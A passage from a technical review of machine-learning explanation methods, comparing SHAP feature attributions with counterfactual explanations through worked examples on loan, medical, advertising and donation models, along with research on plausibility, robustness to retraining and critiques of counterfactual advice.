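| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | +0.84 |
| Recurrence rate | 7.6% | +0.78 |

The model predicted a lower risk for more advanced disease. The usual SHAP plot did not show this because it includes only the ten most important features, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that SHAP failed to detect the reversal, but their table supports a narrower conclusion, since the correlations have the right sign for all seven features. Plotting the SHAP values for stage against stage would have shown the problem. The correlations are an unreliable guide to individual patients, though.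 Tumour diameter has the highest correlation, yet a larger tumour lowered the predicted risk in about a quarter of the tests.

*φ-Table* (2025) separates importance from direction in a simulation with a known formula. Many of the features SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction. For example, a score that depends on x² may vary greatly with x but have no overall tendency to rise or fall as x increases.

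Querying a model shows what it does, but not whether it is wrong. In the bladder cancer trial, 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage had a recurrence, compared with 28.4% at the next stage, so the model had learned a real pattern. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treated advanced cases more aggressively. They refitted the model so that worse values of the seven features could never lower the predicted risk. This hardly changed how well the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients (an AUC of 0.723 against 0.718, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

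### When the attributions can be trusted

The theorem shows that no rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to work on every model in a rich class. A rule may still work on a particular bank's model, but the applicant can't tell from her attributions, because they would look the same either way. She needs to know something else about the model.

If an applicant knows that the model is linear, she can almost always use a feature's SHAP value to work out how changing that feature would change the prediction. A linear model has the same slope inside and outside the neighbourhood, so the richness assumption fails, and each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. For example, if her balance is $5,000 below average and has a SHAP value of +0.5 points, each extra $1,000 lowers her predicted risk by 0.1 points. She can't work this out if her balance is exactly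 average, because the SHAP value is then zero whatever the weight.

Monotone models, in which raising a feature never lowers the score, offer a weaker guarantee. *Shapley in Context* (2026) proves that if a feature pushes the score up in every context, its Shapley value relative to a fixed baseline is positive. The value also grows as the feature gets stronger. But a reader who knows a model is monotone already knows the direction of the feature's effect, so the SHAP values add only an indication of its size.

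Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how simple a model has to be before an explanation carries any information about its other predictions. They imagine a reader who knows the type of model and its score for one case. An explanation is informative if it lets her rule out some pattern of scores on a random sample of other cases. SHAP values are informative in this sense for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth, even if she gets explanations for many cases.

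A case's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can put every other sampled person in a tiny leaf of their own, with any score, without changing those SHAP values. Gradients have a similar weakness unless there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, and so do counterfactuals unless the search guarantees that no closer one exists. Real trees have a maximum depth, but the recipient of an explanation is rarely told what it is, and ruling out one pattern of scores would not establish much.

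You can learn more about the effect of changing a feature by comparing its SHAP values across cases than by looking at a single value. In an additive model, the difference between a feature's SHAP values in two cases equals the effect of changing that feature from one case's value to the other's. For example, the third model in the first table has a SHAP value of −0.5 at x = 0 and −0.4 at x = 0.1, and its score rises by 0.1 between them. Analysts often make such comparisons with a dependence plot, which has the feature on one axis and its SHAP values on the other.

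Interactions can make these plots misleading. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues give an example in which SHAP values rise with age while a patient's predicted risk of heart disease falls. They describe a doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older.

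Suppose a model has just two features, age and chest pain during exercise. When age changes, its SHAP value changes by half the effect on this patient plus half the average effect over the reference values for chest pain. If ten more years would lower this patient's risk by 1 point but raise it by 3 points on average, the SHAP value for age goes up by (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. The SHAP value for chest pain goes down by 2 points, so the total correctly falls by 1 point, but the plot for age shows only the 1-point rise.

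Günther and colleagues address this by adding direct queries of the model to the plot. They take the 50 patients most similar to this one, vary each patient's age, and draw the largest and smallest resulting changes in risk as an envelope. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on similar patients only if the envelope is narrow. They also prove that the model is close to additive in any region where each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature.

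Other researchers have questioned the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness is too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. Its scores matter only relative to one another, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, and their sum has no meaning. The proof does not cover such methods, but someone still has to show that they answer questions about changes correctly. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice of method as a choice of which properties to keep. That seems reasonable for dividing up a score, where there may be no independent right answer, but there is one to the question of whether a larger balance would lower an applicant's risk. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a separate problem, the ranking of strongly correlated features.

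To judge how much a feature matters to a model as a whole, analysts often average its absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the result is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model for which this fails completely. The data lie on a ring, and the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring even though the score clearly depends on that feature. This happens because marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the scores there cancel out the feature's effect.

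Shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values fixes this, because the average then includes those unusual combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's SHAP values are then zero everywhere, the model does not use that feature. For a model with d features and scores between 0 and 1, if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. This bound is loose. With ten features, guaranteeing a typical error under 10 percentage points requires an average absolute SHAP value of no more than 0.01 percentage points.

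## How counterfactual explanations are found

A developer can find out what would reverse a decision by trying different inputs until one does. As with SHAP, there are soon too many combinations to try them all, so a program has to search selectively. Some programs fix the alternative values in advance and look for a set of features to change. Others allow any values and look for the nearest input that gets a different output.

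### Fixing the alternative values

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give each feature one alternative, its reference value, before the search starts. Let C(I) be the decision for a case I, and let I′(E) be the same case after every feature in the set E has moved to its reference value. Then E is a counterfactual explanation if

C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I)

and, for every smaller set S contained in E,

C(I′(S)) = C(I)

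The second condition keeps superfluous features out of the set.

The choice of reference values can determine which explanations are found. Using data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that refused a $28,000 loan. The amount was $16,122 above average and the applicant's income was $9,065 below average. With averages as reference values, the refusal had six explanations, one of which was the loan amount alone. They then used the values expected for otherwise similar applicants who were approved. The amount was only $123 above that reference value, but the income was $32,568 below its own, and low income became the only explanation.

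Moving a feature to its reference value removes the evidence it provided, which suits decisions that a system makes only when there is evidence for them. For example, a fraud detector treats a card payment as legitimate unless something looks suspicious. If it flags a payment made abroad, changing the location to the cardholder's home country removes the suspicious fact. Explaining why it approved an ordinary payment is harder, because there was usually no evidence to remove. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore concentrate on non-default decisions, such as flagging a payment. A loan refusal is also a non-default decision if an applicant with average values would have got the loan.

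### A search step by step

Suppose an applicant earns $45,000, has $3,000 in the bank and a two-year credit history, and wants to borrow $15,000. The reference values are the averages, which are an income of $60,000, $9,000 in the bank, a nine-year credit history and a loan of $10,000. Her estimated probability of default is 18%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of feature sets to try, starting with only the empty set. At each step it takes the set that gives the lowest default probability and checks whether the bank would approve the loan. If the bank would still refuse, the algorithm adds each remaining feature to the set in turn and puts the enlarged sets on the list, leaving out any that contain an explanation already found. If the bank would approve, it tests every smaller combination of the set's features and records the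 smallest one that leads to approval.

| Step | Features moved to average | Default probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 18% | Refused. Add income (14%), balance (15%), amount (16%), history (17%) |
| 2 | Income | 14% | Refused. Add income with balance (12%), with amount (13%), with history (13.5%) |
| 3 | Income, balance | 12% | Refused. Add these two with amount (9%), with history (11%) |
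| 4 | Income, balance, amount | 9% | Approved. Balance and amount alone give 9.5%, so record that pair |
| 5 | Income, balance, history | 11% | Refused. Nothing to add |
| 6 | Income, amount | 13% | Refused. Add these two with history (9.8%) |
| 7 | Income, amount, history | 9.8% | Approved. No smaller combination works, so record all three |

The search began with income because income had the largest effect by itself. Step 4 removed it because the model assigns extra risk to a large loan when the applicant has little in the bank, and changing those two features is enough to change the decision. If the model had no interactions between features, the first set that worked would never need pruning, because the features with the largest individual effects would also have the largest combined effect.

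By default the algorithm stops after 30 steps, so it can miss explanations when there are many features. It scores a pair only after it has tried one of the two features alone. Two features that have no effect separately but reverse the decision together may therefore stay near the bottom of the list. An empty result may mean that the algorithm missed an explanation or that none exists, for instance because the bank would refuse even an entirely average applicant.

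Fixed reference values also limit what the search can find. The applicant above learns that an average balance and an average loan amount would have been enough, but perhaps she could have borrowed $12,000. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that people who asked for too much may want to know the most they could borrow, which requires a different kind of search.

The algorithm can also take into account which features are worth mentioning. Each set gets a cost c(E), and the search tries first the set with the largest score change per unit of cost:

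[f(I) − f(I′(E))] / c(E)

Suppose income has a cost of 4, balance and amount each have a cost of 1, and credit history, which she cannot change quickly, has an infinite cost. Income now has a rating of 4/4 = 1, balance 3 and amount 2, so the search starts with balance. The pair of balance and amount has a rating of 8.5/2 = 4.25, so the algorithm tries it next and finds the explanation without going through income.

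The cost can also reflect how obscure a feature is. In another simulation, Fernández-Loría and colleagues explained why a system would show Facebook users an advertisement for people over 50, based on the pages they had Liked. For one user, the original search returned two obscure pages, including The Hollywood Gossip, which had 1,353 Likes. When the search assigned higher costs to unpopular pages, it returned four that more people would recognise, including Pink Floyd and American Idol. This explanation was longer but probably easier to understand. The search is fast enough for such uses, as the original version explained 500 targeting decisions in about 15 seconds, even though the model had 10,822 features.

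### Looking for a nearby input

Wachter and colleagues let the search choose the values. They look for an input x′ that is close to the original x and has a score f(x′) close to a target y′, by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, they recommend

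d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is feature k's median absolute deviation, meaning the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If this is $15,000 for income and $2,500 for balance, then earning $15,000 more counts as a distance of 1, and having $10,000 more in the bank counts as 4. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

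The nearest input that reverses a decision has no unnecessary changes, because undoing one would give a nearer input that still reverses it. However, an optimiser may get stuck before it finds the nearest input, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

The counterfactuals found depend heavily on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues tested a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. With straight-line distance, the search assigned students race values of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The distance based on median absolute deviations produced more sensible results.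 For example, one black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

That result is evidence that the network used race. Even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, the network may still have used it, because the counterfactual describes only one way of changing the output.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, looks for several counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ, it minimises

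(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The loss is zero once the score passes the threshold by a set margin, so a larger change does not reduce it further. The last term rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a matrix of similarities with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1 and about 0.94 if D is 3. The user can also limit the range of a feature or keep it fixed. This method needs a differentiable model, so DiCE cannot use it on decision trees, whereas the search over sets needs only a score and a decision.

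### When a true counterfactual is implausible

Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "always truthful" to the model, since each one pairs an input with the output the model actually gives. This is guaranteed for any counterfactual that has been checked by running the model on it. But the input may be one that would never occur, and then it is unclear what a person should learn from it.

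Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three results as 7s with high confidence. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The image from a second method looked like an attempt to fool the network. The third method, REVISE, produced something more like a 7, but it relies on a separate model that has learned what real digits look like, so its result may reflect that model more than the network.

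Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should fit what the model has learned about the target class. They find out what it has learned by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them, with some added noise, to increase the model's output for that class. They call a counterfactual unfaithful if it is far from the resulting samples, and implausible if it is far from real members of the class. Their method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search, one for inputs that the model associates only weakly with the target class and one for inputs for which its predictions are uncertain.

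They compared the methods on several datasets. These are the results for two groups of networks trained on Californian house prices, where lower numbers are better:

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also trained to generate realistic data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
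| Also trained to generate realistic data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to generate realistic data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ECCCo gave the least plausible counterfactuals for the ordinary networks, which Altmeyer and colleagues take as a sign that those networks had learned an unrealistic picture of the data. Its counterfactuals were much more plausible for networks that had learned to generate realistic data. On handwritten digits the differences in unfaithfulness were tiny, for instance 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues' method on the simpler network. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure, because it searches for the kind of input that scores well on it.

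A counterfactual can be true of the model's behaviour without meeting this criterion. The almost unchanged 9 is an important fact about the network, and someone testing its security would want to know it. Altmeyer and colleagues' criterion is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model has learned to treat as a typical 7 or a typical good borrower. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues try to improve the model instead of the search. They generate counterfactuals during training and use them to make the model's counterfactuals more plausible, which also makes the model harder to fool.

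### When the model changes

The nearest counterfactual lies just past the decision threshold, so a slight change in the model can reverse its outcome. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and an applicant who needs months to save the recommended amount may be assessed with a newer model that still rejects them.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals become invalid when the model changes. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets, then tested them on 1,000 altered networks per dataset. The alterations included new training data, a different network design and small random changes to the parameters. Counterfactuals found with Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid between 52% and 68% of the time. Retraining from new random starting weights changed only 4.6% of the networks' ordinary predictions on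 average, but it invalidated half of these counterfactuals on a breast cancer dataset.

Several newer methods look for counterfactuals that will remain valid when the model changes. APΔS tests each candidate on copies of the network with slightly altered parameters, and BetaRCE tests it on retrained models. RobX moves the candidate towards a real case where the model's predictions are stable. The table compares the methods on HELOC, a credit dataset, and on the breast cancer data. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

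| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance | Cancer: survived | Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RobX, strict version | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

The most reliable advice usually requires larger changes. On HELOC, the strict version of RobX required changes about three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. APΔS was an exception on HELOC, where its counterfactuals required smaller changes and were much more durable. But its guarantee covers only small changes to the model's parameters. On the cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, compared with 11% after retraining from new starting weights. All these tests used neural networks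 with numeric features, so the figures may differ for the tree ensembles common in lending.

In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) try to produce counterfactuals that are both plausible and durable. They train 40 versions of a model on resampled data and record how strongly these versions agree about each training case. A second model learns what real data look like at each level of agreement. The user then sets a minimum level, and the method searches for a nearby, realistic input that reaches it. Raising the minimum generally moves the counterfactual further from the original case. The method does not formally guarantee a valid result, so the developer still needs to run the original model on the counterfactual to check it.

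Besides retraining, the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) covers other threats to counterfactual explanations, namely disagreement among equally good models, people who carry out the advice imprecisely, and small changes in the original input. One way to handle imprecision is to return a region of acceptable values instead of a single point, an approach that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews.

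Wachter and colleagues have proposed a legal solution in which the counterfactual counts as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender must grant the loan even if its model has changed. This fully protects the applicant from changes to the model, but the lender would sometimes have to make loans that its newer model rates as bad.

The many methods are still hard to compare because studies use different data, models and measures. *CEL* (2026) addresses this with a common benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets.

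### Too many explanations

A decision can have many counterfactual explanations. None can contain another, so the maximum for 12 features with fixed reference values is 924, which occurs if changing any six features, but no fewer, reverses the decision. The number is usually much smaller, but one refused loan in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' simulation had 15. Critics consider having several explanations a disadvantage because people tend to prefer a single simple one.

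Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a cost function can rank the explanations, and that a company can show only the first. They also think it is informative that a decision could have gone differently in several ways. A manager who sees 15 short explanations may infer that the applicant only just missed the threshold. The reply is less convincing when the company and the applicant have different interests, because the company then decides which explanation she sees.

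Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) develop this objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A lender that offers loans at several interest rates must choose which loan the counterfactual describes. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for its most profitable loan without mentioning that a cheaper one was within reach. Every statement in that explanation could be true, so checking the recommended change would not reveal the manipulation.

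### Assumptions about what people can change

Barocas and colleagues' broader criticism is that changing one feature is not the same as taking an action, which can change other features too. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job falls to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, so a raise of less than $5,000 might be enough. An explanation that mentions only income gives him no reason to prefer waiting.

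Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always provide an explanation that works whatever happens to the other features. Suppose a system approves people who have ticked exactly one of two boxes, and someone has ticked neither. Ticking either box would work only if the other stays empty, and ticking both would fail. Nearly all existing methods provide a weaker kind of explanation, a change that works if everything else stays the same.

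The way distance is measured is also questionable. Statistical scaling may make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, because the lenders have different customers. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular person. Someone may also have good reasons to ignore advice to stay in the same job, such as a new job with better health insurance.

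Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They suggest that applicants could rank features by how easily they can change them, and that the search could then prefer the easier changes, but they consider the wider problem unsolved. Barocas and colleagues point out that to give really good advice, a lender would need to know a lot about an applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade the applicant's privacy. Showing many alternatives, or letting people experiment with the model, avoids this but may reveal enough for a competitor to copy the model.

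They recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to choose explanations in the applicant's interest. They also want research on what people do after receiving an explanation, including records of which changes got earlier applicants approved.

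## SHAP and counterfactual explanations of the same decisions

Fernández-Loría and colleagues applied SHAP and counterfactual explanations to the same decisions. They used three small systems whose formulas they wrote, then three simulated businesses with real data. They concluded that SHAP values do not show what would change a decision, even when SHAP explains the decision itself instead of the score.

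### Three small systems

Each system has three features, A1, A2 and A3, which are either 1 or 0. The case to explain has all three at 1, and every reference value is 0. A system decides 1, which could mean approving an application, when its score is at least 1. The scores are:

- System 1: A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3
- System 2: A1·A2
- System 3: A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3

System 1 uses the score from the earlier example, where the SHAP values of A1, A2 and A3 are 6, 6 and 10. A3 has the largest value but no effect on the decision. It adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is also 1, and in those cases the score is already at least 1 without it. Setting A3 to 0 lowers the score from 22 to 2, and the system still approves.

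The obvious remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision, treating approval as a score of 1 and refusal as a score of 0. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) recommends this for models that accept or reject loans. These are the decisions for every combination of features:

| Features equal to 1 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
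| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

System 1 approves if either A1 or A2 is present, so whichever of them arrives first gets all the credit. System 2 needs both, so the credit goes to whichever arrives second. Each of the two features arrives first in half the orders, and both systems therefore have SHAP values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. System 3 reaches the same averages in a more complicated way:

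| Order | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A2, A1, A3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual explanations are different for each system:

| System | SHAP values for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
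| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1, A2} |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1} and {A2} |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}, {A2} and {A3} |

In System 3, A3 has a SHAP value of zero, although setting it to 0 would reverse the decision. Adding A3 last turns a refusal into an approval, while adding it second does the opposite, and these effects cancel in the average. Only the orders in which A3 is added last show what happens if an applicant with all three features loses A3. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) proves more generally that a score based on changing one feature while the rest keep their actual values matches only one of the levels that SHAP averages over.

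Counterfactual explanations lose information too. A system that approves only when all three features are 1 has the same counterfactual explanations as System 3, namely {A1}, {A2} and {A3}. SHAP distinguishes the two systems, because the new system's SHAP values are 1/3 each and System 3's are not. The difference could matter to someone who changes two features at once. If A1 and A3 both become 0, the system that needs all three features refuses, while System 3 approves. Neither kind of explanation therefore determines the whole decision rule, but the counterfactual explanations identify the smallest changes that would reverse this particular decision, which the SHAP values do not.

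### Four refused loans

The simulated lender that refused the $28,000 loan comes from the first case study, which uses 71,938 Lending Club loans, all with 13% interest and a three-year term. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%. The researchers applied SHAP to the decisions on four refused loans.

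The loan amount had the largest SHAP value in all four cases. Loan 1 ($28,000) and Loan 4 had the same most important features, but Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15. The two loans shared only one explanation, the loan amount by itself.

For Loan 4, they then considered only the amount and the income, which the applicant might be able to change. Moving either one to its average would have secured the loan, so there were two counterfactual explanations, and SHAP gave each feature 0.5. If the lender's threshold had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes. There would then have been only one counterfactual explanation, but the SHAP values would still have been 0.5 each. An applicant who responded by only asking for less money would have got the loan under the first threshold but not the second.

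The SHAP values for this model's score would have been more useful than those for its decision. Logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so a feature's SHAP value on that scale is exactly how far the log-odds would fall if the feature moved to its average. Moving a set of features to their averages reverses the refusal if their SHAP values add up to at least the applicant's distance above the threshold in log-odds. Suppose the amount has a SHAP value of 0.40, the income has 0.35, and the applicant is 0.30 above the threshold. Moving either feature to its average is then enough to reverse the refusal. Lowering the threshold from 23% to 20.5% increases the distance to about 0.45, so the applicant needs both changes. A reader with these SHAP values and the threshold could work out every counterfactual explanation, but that information is lost if the score is turned into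 a yes-or-no decision before SHAP is applied.

This shortcut fails when features interact. In System 1, subtracting the SHAP values of A1 and A2 from the score of 22 leaves 10, which is far above the threshold, but the actual score without those two features is 0.

The numbers of explanations also need careful interpretation because several of the 12 features overlap. When every loan has the same rate and term, the monthly instalment is a fixed share of the amount, but the search changes the instalment and the amount separately. The explanation of Loan 1 that changes only the amount therefore describes a loan of about $12,000 with the instalments of a $28,000 loan. The data also include the top and bottom of each applicant's credit-score band as separate features. If the search moved overlapping features together, the 15 explanations for Loan 4 would reduce to three: the amount, the income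 and the credit score.

The same overlap affected the results when Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the averages with model-based reference values. They predicted each feature from the other 11, using a separate linear regression fitted to applicants whom the system would approve. The table shows how far each refused applicant was from the two kinds of reference value.

| Loan | Amount against average | Amount against model | Income against average | Income against model |
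|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$16,122 | +$123 | −$9,065 | −$32,568 |
| 2 | +$15,722 | +$79 | −$9,065 | −$85,302 |
| 3 | +$6,672 | −$13 | −$27,065 | −$29,903 |
| 4 | +$12,372 | +$1 | −$15,065 | −$32,926 |

Low income became the only explanation for Loans 2 and 4, as it had for Loan 1. It was also enough on its own to explain the refusal of Loan 3, but that refusal had two other explanations. Each combined three features, such as high debt relative to income, heavy use of available credit and a short credit history. None of the explanations included the loan amount.

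Fernández-Loría and colleagues infer that these loan amounts were normal for similar applicants. A more likely explanation is that the regression could predict the amount closely from the instalment, which would give a gap near zero for any applicant. Similarly, each end of the credit-score band can be predicted from the other, and the gaps for both were zero for all four loans. The exercise therefore does not establish that income was the main reason for the refusals. It also does not show that counterfactuals are better than SHAP, because SHAP values also depend on the reference values.

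### Thousands of features

The second case study is the Facebook system that advertises to people over 50. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built it from data on 587,745 US users with 10,822 features, again using logistic regression. A hypothetical advertiser targeted the 1% of users with the highest predictions, all above 41.1%.

One of the targeted users was actually 34, with a predicted probability of 42%. The researchers applied SHAP to this decision five times, sampling 4,100 combinations of features each time, and noted the three most important pages. Only Paul McCartney's page made the top three every time. Elvis Presley's made it three times, Bruce Springsteen's twice, and William Shakespeare's and The Hobbit's once each. To get the same three pages every time, the researchers needed eight times as many samples, which increased the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds.

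The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second. It found several explanations, each consisting of a single liked page. The user would not have seen the advertisement if any one of the Likes for McCartney, Presley, Neil Young or Leonard Cohen had been missing. The search uses no random sampling and gives the same answer every time.

The researchers repeated the SHAP test on 500 targeted users. The more pages a user had Liked, the less the five runs agreed. For the users with the most Likes, usually only one page appeared in the top three of every run. Running SHAP five times for all 500 users took about an hour, so a single run for everyone would have taken about 12 minutes. The counterfactual search took 15 seconds.

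These inconsistencies come from sampling error, and exact Shapley values would not have them. They were probably large for the 34-year-old because many pages had similar importance. The estimates in the five top-three lists ranged only from 0.13 to 0.18, so small errors could change the order. The user was also less than a percentage point above the threshold, so removing any one of several pages was enough to change the decision. A company that shows only one of these counterfactuals is also choosing rather arbitrarily, even if it makes the same choice every time.

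Applying SHAP to the decision also made the calculation harder. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values of a logistic regression follow directly from its weights and need no sampling, but this shortcut does not work for the yes-or-no decision. The fast exact algorithms for tree ensembles have a similar limitation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that there is no simple way to adjust their results exactly for a nonlinear transformation of the score, and a yes-or-no threshold is such a transformation.

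### Two models combined

The third case study uses data from the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition to help a US veterans' organisation choose whom to ask for donations by post. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained one tree ensemble to predict whether a household would donate and another to predict how much it would give. Their system multiplied the two predictions and targeted the 5% of households with the largest expected donations.

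For one targeted household, SHAP values were calculated separately for the model predicting the probability of a donation and the model predicting its amount. The two lists of the five most important features had only one feature in common, the percentage of Second World War veterans. Neither list shows whether the household's large recent gift was essential to the decision to target it, or whether its high probability of donating would have been enough.

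All six counterfactual explanations combined the household's average past gift and most recent gift with one or two other features. Yet the average gift had a negative SHAP value in the amount model, which seems to count against sending a letter. A feature can have a negative SHAP value if adding it lowers the prediction a lot in some orders and raises it a little in others, much as the effects of A3 cancel out in System 3.

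This contrast arises partly because the two methods are explaining different outputs. The SHAP values describe the two models separately, while the counterfactuals describe the decision based on their product. The researchers acknowledge that SHAP can also be applied to the expected donation or to the decision, but they do not report those values for this household. The example is therefore good evidence against explaining a combined system one model at a time, but weaker evidence against SHAP.

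### How fair the comparison is

Fernández-Loría and colleagues judge explanations by whether they show what would change the decision, and their own method meets that standard by definition. A risk manager might want to know why System 1 gives one case a score of 22 and another a score of 2. The explanation {A1, A2} would not answer that question, but the SHAP value of 10 for A3 would identify the right feature.

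The case studies have no human participants, so they do not show that anyone would understand or use counterfactual explanations better than SHAP explanations. The detailed examples cover only four loans, a few Facebook users and one household, and do not measure how often SHAP would mislead someone about a decision.

Other studies suggest that the two approaches often agree about which features matter most. *GradCFA* (2026) derived importance scores from counterfactuals for models of credit approval, obesity and fetal health, and SHAP ranked the same feature first in all three. In *CID* (2025), importance scores based on DiCE counterfactuals tended to highlight the same features as SHAP and LIME, although *CID*'s new counterfactual measure highlighted different ones. Agreement on a ranking does not settle the dispute, because Systems 1 and 2 rank their features identically and an applicant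 would still need to know whether to change one feature or two.

### Counterfactual points as reference values

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, try to repair SHAP by changing its reference values. They keep the Shapley formula but compare the applicant with similar people who got the other decision (in their experiments, the 100 nearest in the training data). The resulting values explain why a rejected applicant's score differs from the scores of similar people who were accepted, rather than from the average. Someone with a new account and no mortgage may learn more from that than from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades.

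A SHAP value does not show which way to move a feature, so Albini and colleagues also report a direction, which they take from the new reference points. If similar applicants who succeeded have a higher average income than the rejected applicant, the suggestion is to raise income.

They tested this method, counterfactual SHAP, on two lending datasets and one about wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. A simulated applicant changed only the few features with the largest positive SHAP values, in the suggested directions, until the decision changed. They measured the total movement in percentiles, so going from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income counted as 0.15. On all three datasets, the cases where counterfactual SHAP required less movement than ordinary SHAP outnumbered those where it required more. This was true whether ordinary SHAP used the whole training set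 as its reference or only the people with the opposite outcome or prediction.

Counterfactual SHAP's better results may not come entirely from its new reference points. It also used directions of change chosen for each applicant, while ordinary SHAP used one direction per feature for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. The test does not separate these two effects. The simulated applicants also followed fixed rules, and Albini and colleagues say that it is very hard to predict how real people would respond.

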